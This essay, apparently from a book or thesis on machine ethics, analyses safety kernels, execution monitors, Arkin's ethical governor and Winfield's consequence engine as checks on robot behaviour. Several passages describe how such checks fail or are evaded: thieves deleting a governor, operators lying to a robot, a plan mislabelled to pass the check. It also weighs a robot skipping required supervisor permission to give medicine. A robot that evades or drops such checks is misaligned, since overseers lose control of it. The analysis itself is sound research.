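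A kernel influences the programs above it mainly by withholding things from them. If programs can reach the arm's motor only through a kernel call that rejects any force above a limit, no program can exceed that limit, whether its author was careless or malicious. The kernel can also enforce an order of events, for example by keeping the medicine drawer locked until the robot has scanned the resident's wristband. But it can't make the planner request that the drawer be opened. If the planner has crashed, or a bug makes it fail to respond to fallen residents, the kernel receives no request that it could refuse.

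Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, drew two conditions from Rushby's work. For a kernel to enforce a safety rule:

- the kernel must control all the variables that the rule mentions;
- nothing that software outside the kernel does may be able to break the rule.

Rushby's formula for the condition about outside software is ∀α ∈ op\*: P(α), where op\* is the set of all finite sequences of operations, inside or outside the kernel, and P(α) means that the rule P holds for the sequence α. The designer has to prove this for every sequence, including those a hostile programmer would choose.

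Ammann tried the idea on traffic-light controller software, whose source code can exceed ten megabytes. The kernel stores the colour of each light and the time of its last change, and programs must call the kernel to change a light. It enforces four rules. At least one of any two conflicting directions must have a red light. A light may leave red only after the conflicting lights have been red for a set time. A yellow light must last for a set time. After an error, the lights must flash for a minimum period before normal operation resumes. Ammann sketched proofs that no sequence of operations can break these rules. An earlier published program had a fault that turned a light straight from green to red, and Ammann showed that the kernel would have caught it.

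Traffic engineers also want every green light to last for a minimum time, but the kernel doesn't enforce this. An ambulance may need the light to change early, so breaking the rule is sometimes the safe thing to do. A designer who puts a rule with exceptions in the kernel has to put the exceptions there too, along with the information needed to recognise them.

A controller that turned every light red and left it red would satisfy all four of the kernel's rules. Ammann counts an interruption of service as a safety concern, but the kernel has no rule against it.

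### Why a drug sale looks like a delivery

The traffic light also shows that a check's location affects which faults it can catch. A separate hardware unit outside the controller checks for dangerous signals, applying the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds to every traffic light. Suppose the engineer responsible for one intersection has specified four seconds of yellow followed by two seconds of red in all conflicting directions. A change after five seconds is then unsafe, but the hardware unit allows it because it doesn't have the local settings. The kernel inside the controller has them and blocks the change. However, the hardware unit can detect a short circuit that lights two conflicting greens even when the controller has issued the right commands. Ammann therefore recommends having both.

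A robot's operating-system kernel is in a similar position to the hardware unit. The bytes that move the care robot's arm can be the same whether the packet in its hand holds a resident's prescription or methamphetamine. Any mechanism that decides from those bytes alone must treat both deliveries alike. If it blocks them, residents go without their medicine, and if it allows them, the robot can sell drugs. Better reasoning inside the kernel wouldn't help, because its input is the same in both cases.

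To enforce a ban on drug sales, the kernel would need variables for what a packet contains, who is receiving it and whether that person is paying. The software that estimates these things from camera images and conversations would then become part of the trusted computing base. Even then, the kernel wouldn't fully meet Ammann's condition about control. The traffic-light kernel's record of the lights is normally right because it sets them, whereas a robot's kernel doesn't set the contents of a packet and can only rely on an estimate of them.

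### A magnet in the brain and a research reactor

Wika and Knight (1994), two engineers at the University of Virginia, took the idea further on two real machines. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* describes a kernel that could run alongside a large amount of unreliable software. One machine was an experimental device for brain surgery that moves a small magnet, called a seed, through the patient's brain to a place that needs treatment, such as a tumour. Six superconducting coils around the patient produce the magnetic field, and X-ray cameras track the seed. The other was the university's two-megawatt research reactor.

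Knight and Wika (1994), in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, identified 42 safety policies for the surgical device and, in a preliminary count, 43 for the reactor. These are some of them:

| Machine | Policy |
|---|---|
| Surgical device | An X-ray source must be off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on again |
| Surgical device | The total X-ray dose in an operation must be less than 100 millirem |
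| Surgical device | The current that the software requests for a coil must be between −100 and +100 amperes |
| Surgical device | If the seed moves faster than 2 millimetres per second, the coil currents must go to zero |
| Reactor | The control rods must not come out faster than 1.5 millimetres per second |
| Reactor | If the primary coolant flow is below 3,400 litres per minute, the reactor must shut down |
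| Reactor | The regulating rod must adjust to the power output at least once per second |

These rules all concern quantities that an instrument can measure or the software can count. Several require the machine to act. Cutting the current and shutting down the reactor are still consistent with Rushby's conclusion, because they are simple actions that a kernel can carry out without help from the application, and they bring the machine into a safer state. The rule about the regulating rod is harder to enforce, because refusing commands isn't enough. The kernel would have to adjust the rod itself, or shut the reactor down when an adjustment was late.

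The engineers sorted the policies into twelve categories and chose for their prototype kernel the six most closely connected with the operation of the devices. They left out policies about, for example, configuration data and the information the operator receives. Knight and Wika explain that enforcing these would have brought less benefit and made the kernel worse in quality assurance, cost and performance. In *Safety Analysis*, Knight reported that the group had generated a kernel automatically from a formal specification of the policies and built it into its software for the surgical device. He described its performance in tests as excellent.

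This is good evidence that a safety kernel is practical for numerical rules about devices. The guarantee is also strong. According to *Enforcing safety policies in advanced digital reactor control systems* (1994), if the kernel operates correctly, the system complies with the policies no matter what most of the other software does.

The guarantee does not cover the purpose of an action. For example, one policy for the surgical device requires a check, before the seed moves, that the currents will push it within five degrees of the desired direction. If the surgeon has entered the wrong direction, currents that push the seed that way will still pass the check.

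### Schneider's theorem

Schneider (2000) gives the mathematical version of this view in *Enforceable Security Policies*. The paper deals with execution monitors, which watch a program's steps and stop the program if its next step would break a security policy. Reference monitors, security kernels and firewalls are execution monitors in this sense.

An execution is a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and a policy can be any condition on the set of a program's possible executions. An execution monitor can use only the steps so far and the step the program is about to take. Schneider derived three requirements from this limit. In the formulas, P̂(σ) means that the execution σ is acceptable, and τσ means the finite execution τ followed by σ.

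1. The policy must judge each execution by itself: P(Π) holds exactly when P̂(σ) holds for every σ in the set Π. The monitor can't compare what the program is doing with what it might have done instead.
2. If a finite execution is unacceptable, every continuation of it must be unacceptable too: ¬P̂(τ) ⇒ ¬P̂(τσ) for every σ. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
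3. An unacceptable execution must already be unacceptable after some finite number of steps: ¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ¬P̂(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. Otherwise there would be no moment at which the monitor should intervene.

A policy that meets these requirements is a safety property, meaning that some bad thing never happens and any violation shows after finitely many steps. An execution monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties. The "bad thing" doesn't have to be dangerous, so "never print the letter e" is also a safety property.

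Schneider notes that Rushby had already concluded that kernels can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties, which require that something good happens. But Rushby's argument was informal and applied only to the functions of a kernel. In Schneider's theorem, the steps can be anything from single memory accesses to high-level operations, and the monitor can be anywhere.

Schneider's simplest example is a policy that bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file, to stop it from leaking what it reads. A monitor can enforce this with an automaton that has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The automaton starts in "no file read", which allows every step, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. That state allows every step except sending a message. If the program tries to send one, the automaton has no transition for that step, and the monitor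 stops the program.

A similar automaton could stop a care robot that has handled soiled linen from touching a resident until the robot has disinfected its gripper.

| Current state | Robot's next step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Handle soiled linen | Go to "soiled" |
| Clean | Anything else | Stay in "clean" |
| Soiled | Disinfect the gripper | Go to "clean" |
| Soiled | Touch a resident | No transition, so the monitor stops the robot |
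| Soiled | Anything else | Stay in "soiled" |

The monitor has to store only the current state, and a programmer could write it in a few lines. Recognising the steps is much harder. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the program, and the designer must identify them all. Likewise, the robot might touch a resident with its elbow while reaching for a blanket. To recognise "handle soiled linen", it has to tell a soiled sheet from a clean one, probably with a camera. If the camera software misclassifies a soiled sheet as clean, the monitor stays in the wrong state and allows the robot to touch the resident.

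In another of Schneider's examples, once customer C has paid, a seller may do nothing except serve C. A monitor can enforce this, but the seller can still keep the money and stop working. The stronger policy, that payment guarantees service, isn't a safety property, because however long the customer has waited, the service might still come.

The definition of a safety property also explains why a robot can obey a pure prohibition by doing nothing, provided the prohibition can be obeyed at all. Every sequence of steps is a continuation of the empty sequence, in which the robot does nothing. If the empty sequence broke a safety property, then by the second requirement every other sequence would break it too. Schneider also warns that a monitor can enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one, and that the strictest policy allows no executions at all. A nursing home that judged an ethical layer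 only by how many forbidden acts it prevented would therefore give the highest rating to a robot that never left its charging station.

### Deadlines and added actions

An idle robot can break a rule if the passing of time counts as a step. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that nobody should have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation is detectable as soon as the time is up. But an execution monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program.

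Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this into the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. For a monitor to be able to enforce a policy, every violation must, roughly speaking, come about through an action that the monitor can prevent. They compare these two policies:

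- After a failure, there must be no login for at least three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

The monitor can enforce the login policy by observing the failure, counting the ticks and blocking logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce the delivery policy, because that policy isn't broken until the fourth tick without a delivery, and the monitor can't prevent a tick.

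Basin and colleagues show that if a finite automaton can express a rule, as with the linen rule, a computer can decide whether the rule is enforceable and, if so, construct the monitor. The decision problem is PSPACE-complete, so complicated rules may take a very long time to check. Designers of an ethical layer could still use such a test to find which of their rules would have no effect.

A program monitor can do more than stop the program when it detects a violation. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. They proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. For example, if a robot must record every dose it gives and its planner omits an entry, an edit automaton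 can write it. Shields also need more than the power to stop a program, because they replace a learned controller's unsafe actions.

This weakens the claim that a small layer can't do anything about omissions. But in the mathematics, inserting an action means adding one symbol to the output, which always works. Adding an entry to a database is nearly as reliable, but helping a fallen resident is much harder. The monitor would have to detect the fall, find a clear path to her and lift her without hurting her. It would then contain some of the most difficult software on the robot and would no longer be small. A more realistic action for the monitor to insert is a call to a nurse.

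Stopping can also do harm. When the surgical device cuts its coil currents, the force on the seed disappears. A robot that stops halfway through lifting a resident out of bed leaves her hanging in the air. The monitor's designer therefore has to specify a safe way to finish the lift, and that code becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Ligatti and colleagues found exactly one computable safety property that no program monitor can enforce, the one under which everything is a violation. A badly written ethical code could amount to this. If it forbids lifting a resident without a second carer, leaving her on the floor, and calling for help at night, then a robot alone with a fallen resident at night has no permitted option, and no monitor can provide one.

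### Six rules for a care robot

These results are about computer security and the safety of machines. Applying them to ethics is an inference, and the outcome depends on how one words each ethical rule. On a fairly natural reading, six rules for a care robot come out like this:

| Rule | Type of rule | What a small monitor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Never exceed this force on a person | Safety property | Limit the force of the motors |
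| Never give a second dose within four hours | Safety property | Block the second dose, if it can recognise every dose |
| Help a fallen resident within 60 seconds | Safety property that depends on the clock | Call a nurse |
| Answer every resident's call eventually | Liveness property | Nothing by blocking; it could insert reminders |
| Do not deceive | Possibly a safety property, if the steps include the robot's beliefs and intentions | Very little, because it lacks this information |
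| Treat residents fairly | Depends on the meaning of "fairly" | Withhold information that the robot could use to discriminate |

The rule about a second dose has the same form as Basin and colleagues' login policy, and the rule about a fallen resident has the same form as their delivery policy. Even the force rule isn't fully enforceable. If a resident stumbles against a stationary arm, the force on her may exceed the limit even though the robot did nothing. The monitor can only observe her movement, not prevent it. Engineers would have to replace the rule with a narrower one, that the arm never pushes with more than a certain force.

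Schneider's theorem doesn't rule out a ban on deception. Suppose deceiving means saying something one believes to be false in order to mislead somebody. If each step included the robot's beliefs and intentions, as a formula in DCEC might, the violation would be complete as soon as the robot spoke. The obstacle is Ammann's condition about variables, because a kernel passes sound samples to a loudspeaker and has no access to the meaning of the sentence or to what the robot believes. A robot can also mislead by keeping quiet, which leaves the kernel no sound to check, for instance by not correcting a resident who thinks her daughter is coming today.

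If fairness means that no resident has to wait more than twice as long as any other, the robot's log for the day is enough to check whether it was fair. But fairness might also mean that a poor resident receives the same care she would have received if she were rich. The log isn't enough to check that, because it depends on what the robot would have done in a different situation. Security engineers have met this problem with information-flow policies, which forbid one quantity from revealing anything about another. Fairness in the second sense is such a policy, because it forbids any flow of information from a resident's wealth to her care. Whether information flows in a given execution depends partly on other possible executions, so these policies fail Schneider's first requirement.

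Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy, which guarantees that no such flow occurs. A kernel could take the same approach to fairness by denying the planner all access to the billing records, which requires only an ordinary file permission. The planner could then not use those records to favour richer residents. It might still infer a resident's wealth from the size of her room, so this guarantee covers only one source of unfairness. Even so, the guarantee would be valuable in an ethical layer, and it needs no ethical reasoning.

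### The reply from static analysis

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord could reply that their substrate is more than an execution monitor, because it also reasons in advance about plans and module descriptions. This takes it outside Schneider's theorem. Schneider explicitly excludes compilers and theorem provers, because they analyse a program's text to draw conclusions about all its possible executions. A theorem prover found the contradiction in the drug-selling example. Schneider left open how much power such analysis adds.

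Later work supports the reply. Ligatti and colleagues report a result by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett that a monitor with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more than analysis before the program runs can. It therefore makes sense for a layer to examine a module at installation and then also check the robot's actions.

Reasoning about plans would help with the drug sale, because a plan that lists all the innocent-looking steps together with the goal of earning money is easier to recognise. Reasoning about modules can even help with omissions. Suppose the nursing home wants to install a module that forbids the robot to leave an open medicine trolley. The robot already has a duty to help anyone who falls, and its knowledge base includes the case of a resident who falls while the trolley is open. Assuming the robot keeps all its rules, adding the new module produces a contradiction.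 The substrate can report this before anyone has fallen, which an execution monitor can't do.

The reply is correct about the theorem, but Ammann's condition is still a problem. The substrate gets its information about a plan from the planner, and about a module from a description that the maker may have written. If COLT's plan describes the drug sale as "deliver comfort item", the substrate will reason correctly from a false premise.

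Security researchers have a partial remedy called proof-carrying code. As Schneider describes it, a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a policy, and the computer checks the proof mechanically before running the program. The proof is about the code itself, so a misleading description of the program won't help it pass. The researchers applied the method to policies such as memory protection, which can be stated in terms of a program's instructions. To prove that an empathy module never leads to drug dealing, its maker would have to define drug dealing in those terms and make assumptions about every patient the robot might meet.

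Analyzing a program before it runs also has a mathematical limit. According to Ligatti and colleagues, Hamlen and his co-authors showed that such analysis can enforce only decidable properties, meaning those for which an algorithm gives the right answer for every program. Most interesting questions about what a program will do are undecidable. A cautious substrate could avoid this problem by rejecting every module it can't prove harmless, but it would also reject some good modules. If one of these was the module for helping people who have fallen, the caution would itself cause an omission.

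The reply also weakens the case for putting the ethical layer in the operating system. The substrate gains its additional power from information about plans and modules, which is in the applications and the middleware. For ethical rules, a check in one of these higher layers would therefore have far more of the relevant information than one in the kernel. A monitor also doesn't have to be in the kernel to be unavoidable. Schneider and a colleague built two prototypes, one for Intel processors and one for the Java virtual machine, that insert the monitor into the code of the program it watches so that the program can't bypass it. One then has to trust the tools that insert the code.

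## Rival placements: a separate ethics component, or moral reasoning throughout the robot

Much of the information an ethical check needs is in a robot's applications and middleware, so putting the check there may seem simplest. Several roboticists have done this, but they disagree about the design. Some want a separate component that checks the robot's planned actions. Others argue that no single component can get good enough information, so moral reasoning has to be part of how the robot perceives, plans and talks to people.

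### Arkin's ethical governor

An ethical governor is a separate component that vetoes or changes a robot's proposed actions on ethical grounds. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues credit Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with the earliest practical proposal. He took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin designed his for armed robots, and it examines only lethal actions. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's behaviour and the controllers that carry it out.

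The governor receives the proposed action, the robot's perceptions, outside intelligence and a set of constraints. The constraints come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and each one either forbids an attack or requires it. From the perceptions, the governor derives statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then works through these steps:

1. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
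2. If no constraint requires the attack, it blocks it too.
3. Otherwise, it searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage.
4. If even that damage is too great for a target of this military importance, it blocks the attack.

The governor therefore blocks actions by default. When it vetoes one, it reports which constraint caused the veto, so that the planning software or a human commander can choose a different action.

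Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and its control software ordered an attack. The governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack but chose a release point for the bomb that spared both buildings, though the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi.

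In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), Arkin called the governor a "bolt on component" that grants or denies permission through a permission-to-fire variable. Like the lock on the gun in Ashby's scheme, the governor works because every attack has to go through the trigger.

The governor's verdicts also depend on the accuracy of the robot's perceptions. Each target identification has a degree of certainty, and the mission sets a minimum. Arkin's group admitted that accurate identification in war was a major assumption. If the vision software identifies a wedding party as a group of soldiers with high certainty, the governor will apply the laws of war to the wrong facts.

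Arkin told Weng that his design puts ethical constraints in the robot's individual behaviours as well as in the governor, so a proposed attack should be acceptable before it reaches the governor. Another component imitates guilt. If an attack does more damage than the robot predicted, this component makes the robot less likely to fire in similar circumstances. Arkin also wanted these robots used only in narrow situations, such as clearing a building, because he thought it impossible to encode all the laws of war.

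His group later adapted the governor for health care, where it monitors a patient and a carer and makes the robot intervene if, for example, the patient starts yelling. This version prompts actions rather than blocking them.

### Winfield's consequence engine

Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory also wanted a robot that would act to prevent harm. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a consequence engine, a component that simulates each action open to the robot to predict the results for the robot and anyone nearby, then uses the predictions to guide the robot's choice.

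Suppose a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine scores each predicted outcome from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 0 | 10 | She falls in |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Move right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | She falls in |

The engine then applies a simple rule. If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for her. Here it moves right and bumps into her. This would normally be a fault, but if the rule had only prohibited collisions, the robot would have let her fall.

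Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One robot, A, had a consequence engine. Another, H, stood in for the human and drove straight towards a virtual hole 60 centimetres square, which it couldn't detect. H had ordinary collision avoidance, so A could save it by getting in its way. Every half second, A's engine simulated about 30 possible actions, each for ten seconds into the future. They report that A saved H every time, but don't give the number of runs.

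They then added a second endangered robot, H2, and ran the experiment 33 times. According to Winfield's blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* (2014), A saved both robots in 3 runs, one in 16, and neither in 14. It had enough time to save one, but sometimes it "dithers", as he put it, starting towards one robot and then turning to the other until both are lost.

The engine makes new predictions every half second and keeps no record of earlier ones. This helps correct errors, because the predictions improve as A gets closer to H. It presumably also explains the dithering, since nothing commits A to a rescue it has started. The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought the choice was a matter for ethicists. That is reasonable for a choice between two people, but a rule to finish a rescue once started is much less controversial and would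 probably have prevented many of the 14 failures.

The experiment avoided most perception problems because an external camera system tracked the robots and the programmers had entered the hole's position in advance. A care robot would have to detect for itself that a resident was in danger, and from what. The simulator also ran on a laptop because the e-puck's computer was too weak.

### What model checking proved about the engine

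A separate component is easier to analyse than a whole robot. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) analysed a consequence engine with a model checker, software that checks whether a property holds in every possible run of a program. Model checking requires a finite number of states, which a physical arena doesn't have, so they wrote a new version of the engine and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. On each turn the robot could move to any square, and each of two simulated humans had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole.

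The new engine ranks actions by a strict order of priority. Let D_h(a) be the total severity of the outcomes that the engine predicts for actor h if the robot does a. The engine keeps action a only if

D_h(a) ≤ D_h(a′) for every other available action a′.

It applies this filter for humans first, and then applies it for the robot to the actions that are left. No benefit to the robot can therefore outweigh a danger to a human. In the example of the woman and the hole, the filter for humans leaves only "move right", so the robot's own safety makes no difference.

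The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't confirm that the humans never fell into the hole, because sometimes one did. The group did prove the narrower property that if the robot believed a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to her, it never came to believe she had fallen in.

Despite the proved property, one of the two humans still fell into the hole with a probability of about 72 percent. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, close to its goal, and when this human was then in danger, the hole was in the robot's way. The property doesn't cover such cases because there was no safe path. But the robot's own move had removed that path, and the engine couldn't anticipate this because it evaluates only one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine can't recognise an action that will later leave the robot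 with only unethical options.

They also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human or the robot falling into the hole, and a human or the robot colliding with something. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 cases in all. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for all the other actions.

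A reference monitor needs this kind of complete analysis, according to Anderson's study. The analysis proves that the engine ranks its predictions in the intended order, but not that the predictions are accurate, which depends on the simulator, or that the order is ethically right. Designers have to supply the order, and the engine rates a given outcome as equally bad in every context.

Other methods test the ethics more directly. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses the model-checking work alongside Michael and Susan Anderson's "ethical Turing test", in which ethicists compare a machine's choices with their own. Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe one such test in which five ethicists agreed with the machine in 75 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the subject. The most disputed question was whether a carer should accept a patient's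 decision about treatment or try to change their mind. Model checking and the ethical Turing test examine different things, so a component could pass both.

### A kernel that only keeps programs apart

A governor or consequence engine is useful only if other programs can't bypass it. If any module can write to the arm's motor port, it can move the arm without being checked. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed a way to prevent programs from bypassing a component while keeping that component's rules out of the kernel. He wrote that "policy enforcement is not the concern of a security kernel".

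Rushby objected that designers were putting one policy in the kernel and imposing it on every program, even though ordinary work required exceptions. For example, the usual secrecy policy stops a highly classified program from altering less classified files. A program that manages the printer needs a high classification to read everyone's files, but then it can't delete an unclassified file after printing it. Designers therefore exempted such programs from the policy.

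One system, the ACCAT Guard, passed messages between a secret network and a less secret one. Its kernel allowed information to flow only towards the secret network. Messages in the other direction needed a human officer's approval and had to go through programs exempt from this rule. Verifying these programs took far more effort than planned.

An ethical substrate could have the same problem. If designers exempted one program from a ban on damaging property so that it could respond to a fire, people would have to trust that program as well as the substrate.

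Rushby suggested imagining each component in its own box, with cables only where the design requires them. His example is a device that encrypts messages from a computer before they enter a network. One component receives the messages and another sends the encrypted data. The two need to exchange some unencrypted information, such as packet headers, so a second cable bypasses the encryption unit. The receiving component's software is too large to verify and might leak messages through this cable. Rushby therefore put a small "censor" on the cable, which passes only traffic that looks like legitimate headers. The receiving component can't avoid the censor, because there is no other unencrypted route. The censor can reduce leaks to an acceptable rate, though it doesn't stop them all.

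A separation kernel recreates these boxes and cables on a single processor. Rushby described a working example, built at a British government laboratory, that occupied only about 5,000 words of memory. This kernel gave each program a fixed area of memory, assigned each device permanently to one program, and contained no secrecy rules.

To verify such a kernel, one first "cuts" the permitted channels by giving each end its own copy of the memory they share. One then proves that the programs are completely isolated. Suppose the kernel runs a planner and an arm driver. Let X be the state of the whole machine, and let P(X) and D(X) be the parts visible to the planner and the driver. For every operation that the kernel performs for the planner, changing the state from X to Y, these two conditions must hold:

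- P(Y) is exactly what the operation would have produced from P(X) on a private machine;
- D(Y) = D(X), so nothing has changed for the driver.

The same applies with the roles reversed. Rushby adds four conditions for input and output devices. If the programs are isolated once the permitted channels are cut, those channels were the only ones between them.

A robot designer could use this kernel to make a governor unavoidable. A simple arrangement for the care robot might look like this:

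| Program | Where it can send commands | Device it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, COLT and other modules | Governor | None |
| Governor | Arm driver | None |
| Arm driver | Nowhere else | Arm motor |

COLT could contain any code, but it couldn't move the arm unless the governor passed on its request. The kernel would need no information about patients or drugs. The governor could work with requests such as "hand this packet to this person", which mean much more than the bytes sent to a motor port. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that the operating system has to contain the ethics because every module depends on it. This design is a strong answer, because the operating system needs to enforce only that requests to move the arm go through the governor.

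The arrangement must guarantee that the arm does what the governor approved. If the planner sends a description of an action together with the joint angles, the description may not match the angles. If software below the governor calculates the angles from the description, that software becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Timing also matters more on a robot than in Rushby's example. His kernel let each program run until it gave up the processor. On a robot with such a kernel, a faulty module could stop the governor from running, perhaps while the robot was lifting a resident out of bed.

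### Briggs and the perfect ethical reasoner

Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that a robot could behave badly even if its governor could not be bypassed and its ethical reasoning were perfect. Other software has to turn camera images, conversations and background knowledge into the statements the governor reasons about, and any of these statements might be wrong.

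To show this, Briggs, then at Tufts University, imagined a robot whose only ethical rule is never to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. Checking this rule is trivial. A red tower belongs to someone who isn't there, and the robot correctly refuses an order to knock it down. The operator then steers the robot to face the tower and tells it to go straight ahead. The robot knocks the tower down because it has no rule connecting "go straight ahead" with "knock down the tower".

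A programmer could add that rule, but the tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it. If the robot can also throw, move or repaint things, the possibilities multiply. A robot that tried to consider them all would never get anything done. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without examining countless irrelevant ones.

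The operator can also lie. Briggs imagines a series of improved robots:

- One believes everything it hears, so it knocks down the red tower when the operator says that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green.
- Another trusts its own sensors over the operator, but accepts the claim that the tower's owner has just given it away.
- A third stops believing an operator who has given a forbidden order. It then becomes useless to honest people who have simply mixed up the towers.

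To tell a mistake from a trick, the robot would have to find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the order will do and still wants it carried out. Briggs suggests that the robot could ask, for example by pointing out that going straight ahead will knock down the tower. An honest operator would probably apologise, but the robot also needs some way to judge people's beliefs and intentions, because a dishonest operator could lie again.

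Briggs is right that a good ethical reasoner isn't sufficient. His argument applies equally to the ethical substrate, which would receive the same statements. His examples show that much of the work of behaving ethically happens before any request reaches the checkpoint. But his argument doesn't show that a checkpoint is unnecessary, and spreading moral reasoning through the robot wouldn't by itself make it harder to deceive.

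### Scheutz's case for moral competence throughout the robot

Matthias Scheutz, also at Tufts, goes further in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, calling for moral capabilities "deeply integrated" into a robot's control architecture. He argues that almost any everyday decision can become a moral one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might start up with a cat on top of it, and the cat might sprain its ankle jumping off. The robot would have no way of detecting that it had harmed the cat.

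Scheutz considers what happens if engineers add moral rules to an ordinary decision-making program one at a time. They might begin with a list of forbidden actions. The robot then does nothing when its usual action is on the list, but doing nothing can also be wrong, so they add inaction to the list. Eventually the robot reaches a situation where every option is forbidden. The engineers could let it choose the action with the highest utility, a number that measures how well an action serves the robot's goals. But if the number reflects only things like battery use, the robot may call for help and wait instead of carrying a badly injured person to hospital. To include moral values in the number, the engineers need a way to weigh them against energy and time, and the right weights may differ between situations.

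His main example is a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. The robot has to keep her pain as low as possible, but it also has to consult a remote supervisor before giving her any medicine. One morning she is in agony and asks for a painkiller. The robot has information that the drug would be harmless, but the wireless connection is down, so it can't reach the supervisor. It must either break the rule about permission or let her suffer.

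Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, express the dilemma in deontic logic. In the notation used earlier, the premises are:

1. ¬permission ⇒ Ob(¬give-drug)
2. in-pain ⇒ Ob(give-drug)
3. ¬permission
4. in-pain

These four premises imply both Ob(give-drug) and Ob(¬give-drug), which standard deontic logic treats as a contradiction. An ethical substrate would detect the contradiction, but the patient would still be in pain. Looking for the repair with the fewest edits wouldn't determine which premise to delete, because deleting any one of the four removes the contradiction.

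Scheutz and Malle offer a possible solution based on Kant's principle that "ought implies can". Since the robot can't get permission, it has no duty to get it, and they suggest that it may then also drop the rule against giving the drug without permission. The last step doesn't follow. The robot can withhold the drug, so Kant's principle doesn't cancel its duty to do so. The principle implies only that the robot can't have a duty to give the drug and also a duty to withhold it, and doesn't determine which one to give up.

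Such an exception would also be easy to exploit. A patient addicted to painkillers could unplug the router and ask for more. Briggs mentions research on a similar problem, in which doctors have to judge whether patients are lying to get prescriptions.

Scheutz thinks that a human carer's decision would depend on how bad the pain was, on empathy, on willingness to ignore strict orders and on being able to justify the decision afterwards. He and Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, therefore want moral competence to involve many parts of the robot. Its perception system should detect when someone is breaking a norm, and its planner should treat duties and prohibitions as limits on possible plans. The robot should also be able to model people's emotional reactions and explain its decisions to them. Scheutz and Malle concede that nobody yet knows exactly what human moral competence consists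 of.

Their first practical step was more modest: they modified DIARC, the robot architecture to which the Rensselaer group attached its ethical stack. DIARC's Action Manager carries out scripts, which are sequences of actions that lead to a goal, and it now receives a list of forbidden actions with each script. If a script contains a forbidden action, the Action Manager searches for an alternative, with the planner's help if necessary. If it finds none, it queries a moral reasoning component, where the robot has one, to determine whether breaking the rule would be better than obeying it. In the painkiller case, breaking the rule might be better.

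The Action Manager can also receive a list of forbidden states, such as a patient being dehydrated. Designers then don't have to list every action that might lead to one. But the robot has to work out whether a planned state implies a forbidden one, and this reasoning might never end. Scheutz and Malle hadn't yet found the best way to limit it.

This implementation is closer to a governor than their general argument suggests, because the Action Manager is a single point where the robot checks scripts before running them. Its advantage is that it works closely with the planner and can request a different plan instead of just rejecting one.

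### The parables again

Neither approach would reliably have stopped Illium's care robot from selling drugs. Arkin's original governor checks only lethal force, so it would not have evaluated the sale. Winfield's engine predicted ten seconds ahead. Handing over a packet makes no one less safe in that time, so the engine would treat the sale as safe. It would have to predict events over weeks to account for an addict's relapse, and it would then also have to account for what happens to the historian's daughter.

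Moral reasoning throughout the robot would have had a better chance. A planner that treated the ban on drug dealing as a limit on its plans might have rejected the scheme before the robot bought any chemicals. A robot that could discuss its plans with people might have mentioned the daughter to a social worker. However, Scheutz's approach seems to require a designer who controls the whole architecture, and a company that buys modules like COLT doesn't have that control. If each module does part of the moral reasoning, a bad module can also spoil that part.

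In the other parable, thieves deleted a military robot's ethical controls. Arkin's governor is a separate program, so thieves could delete it in the same way. Winfield and colleagues say that their robot works normally without its consequence engine. This is convenient for engineers, but it also means that thieves could remove the engine and still have a working robot. Moral reasoning that is closely integrated with perception and planning would be harder to remove without damaging the robot. But in DIARC, a thief might only need to supply an empty list of forbidden actions.

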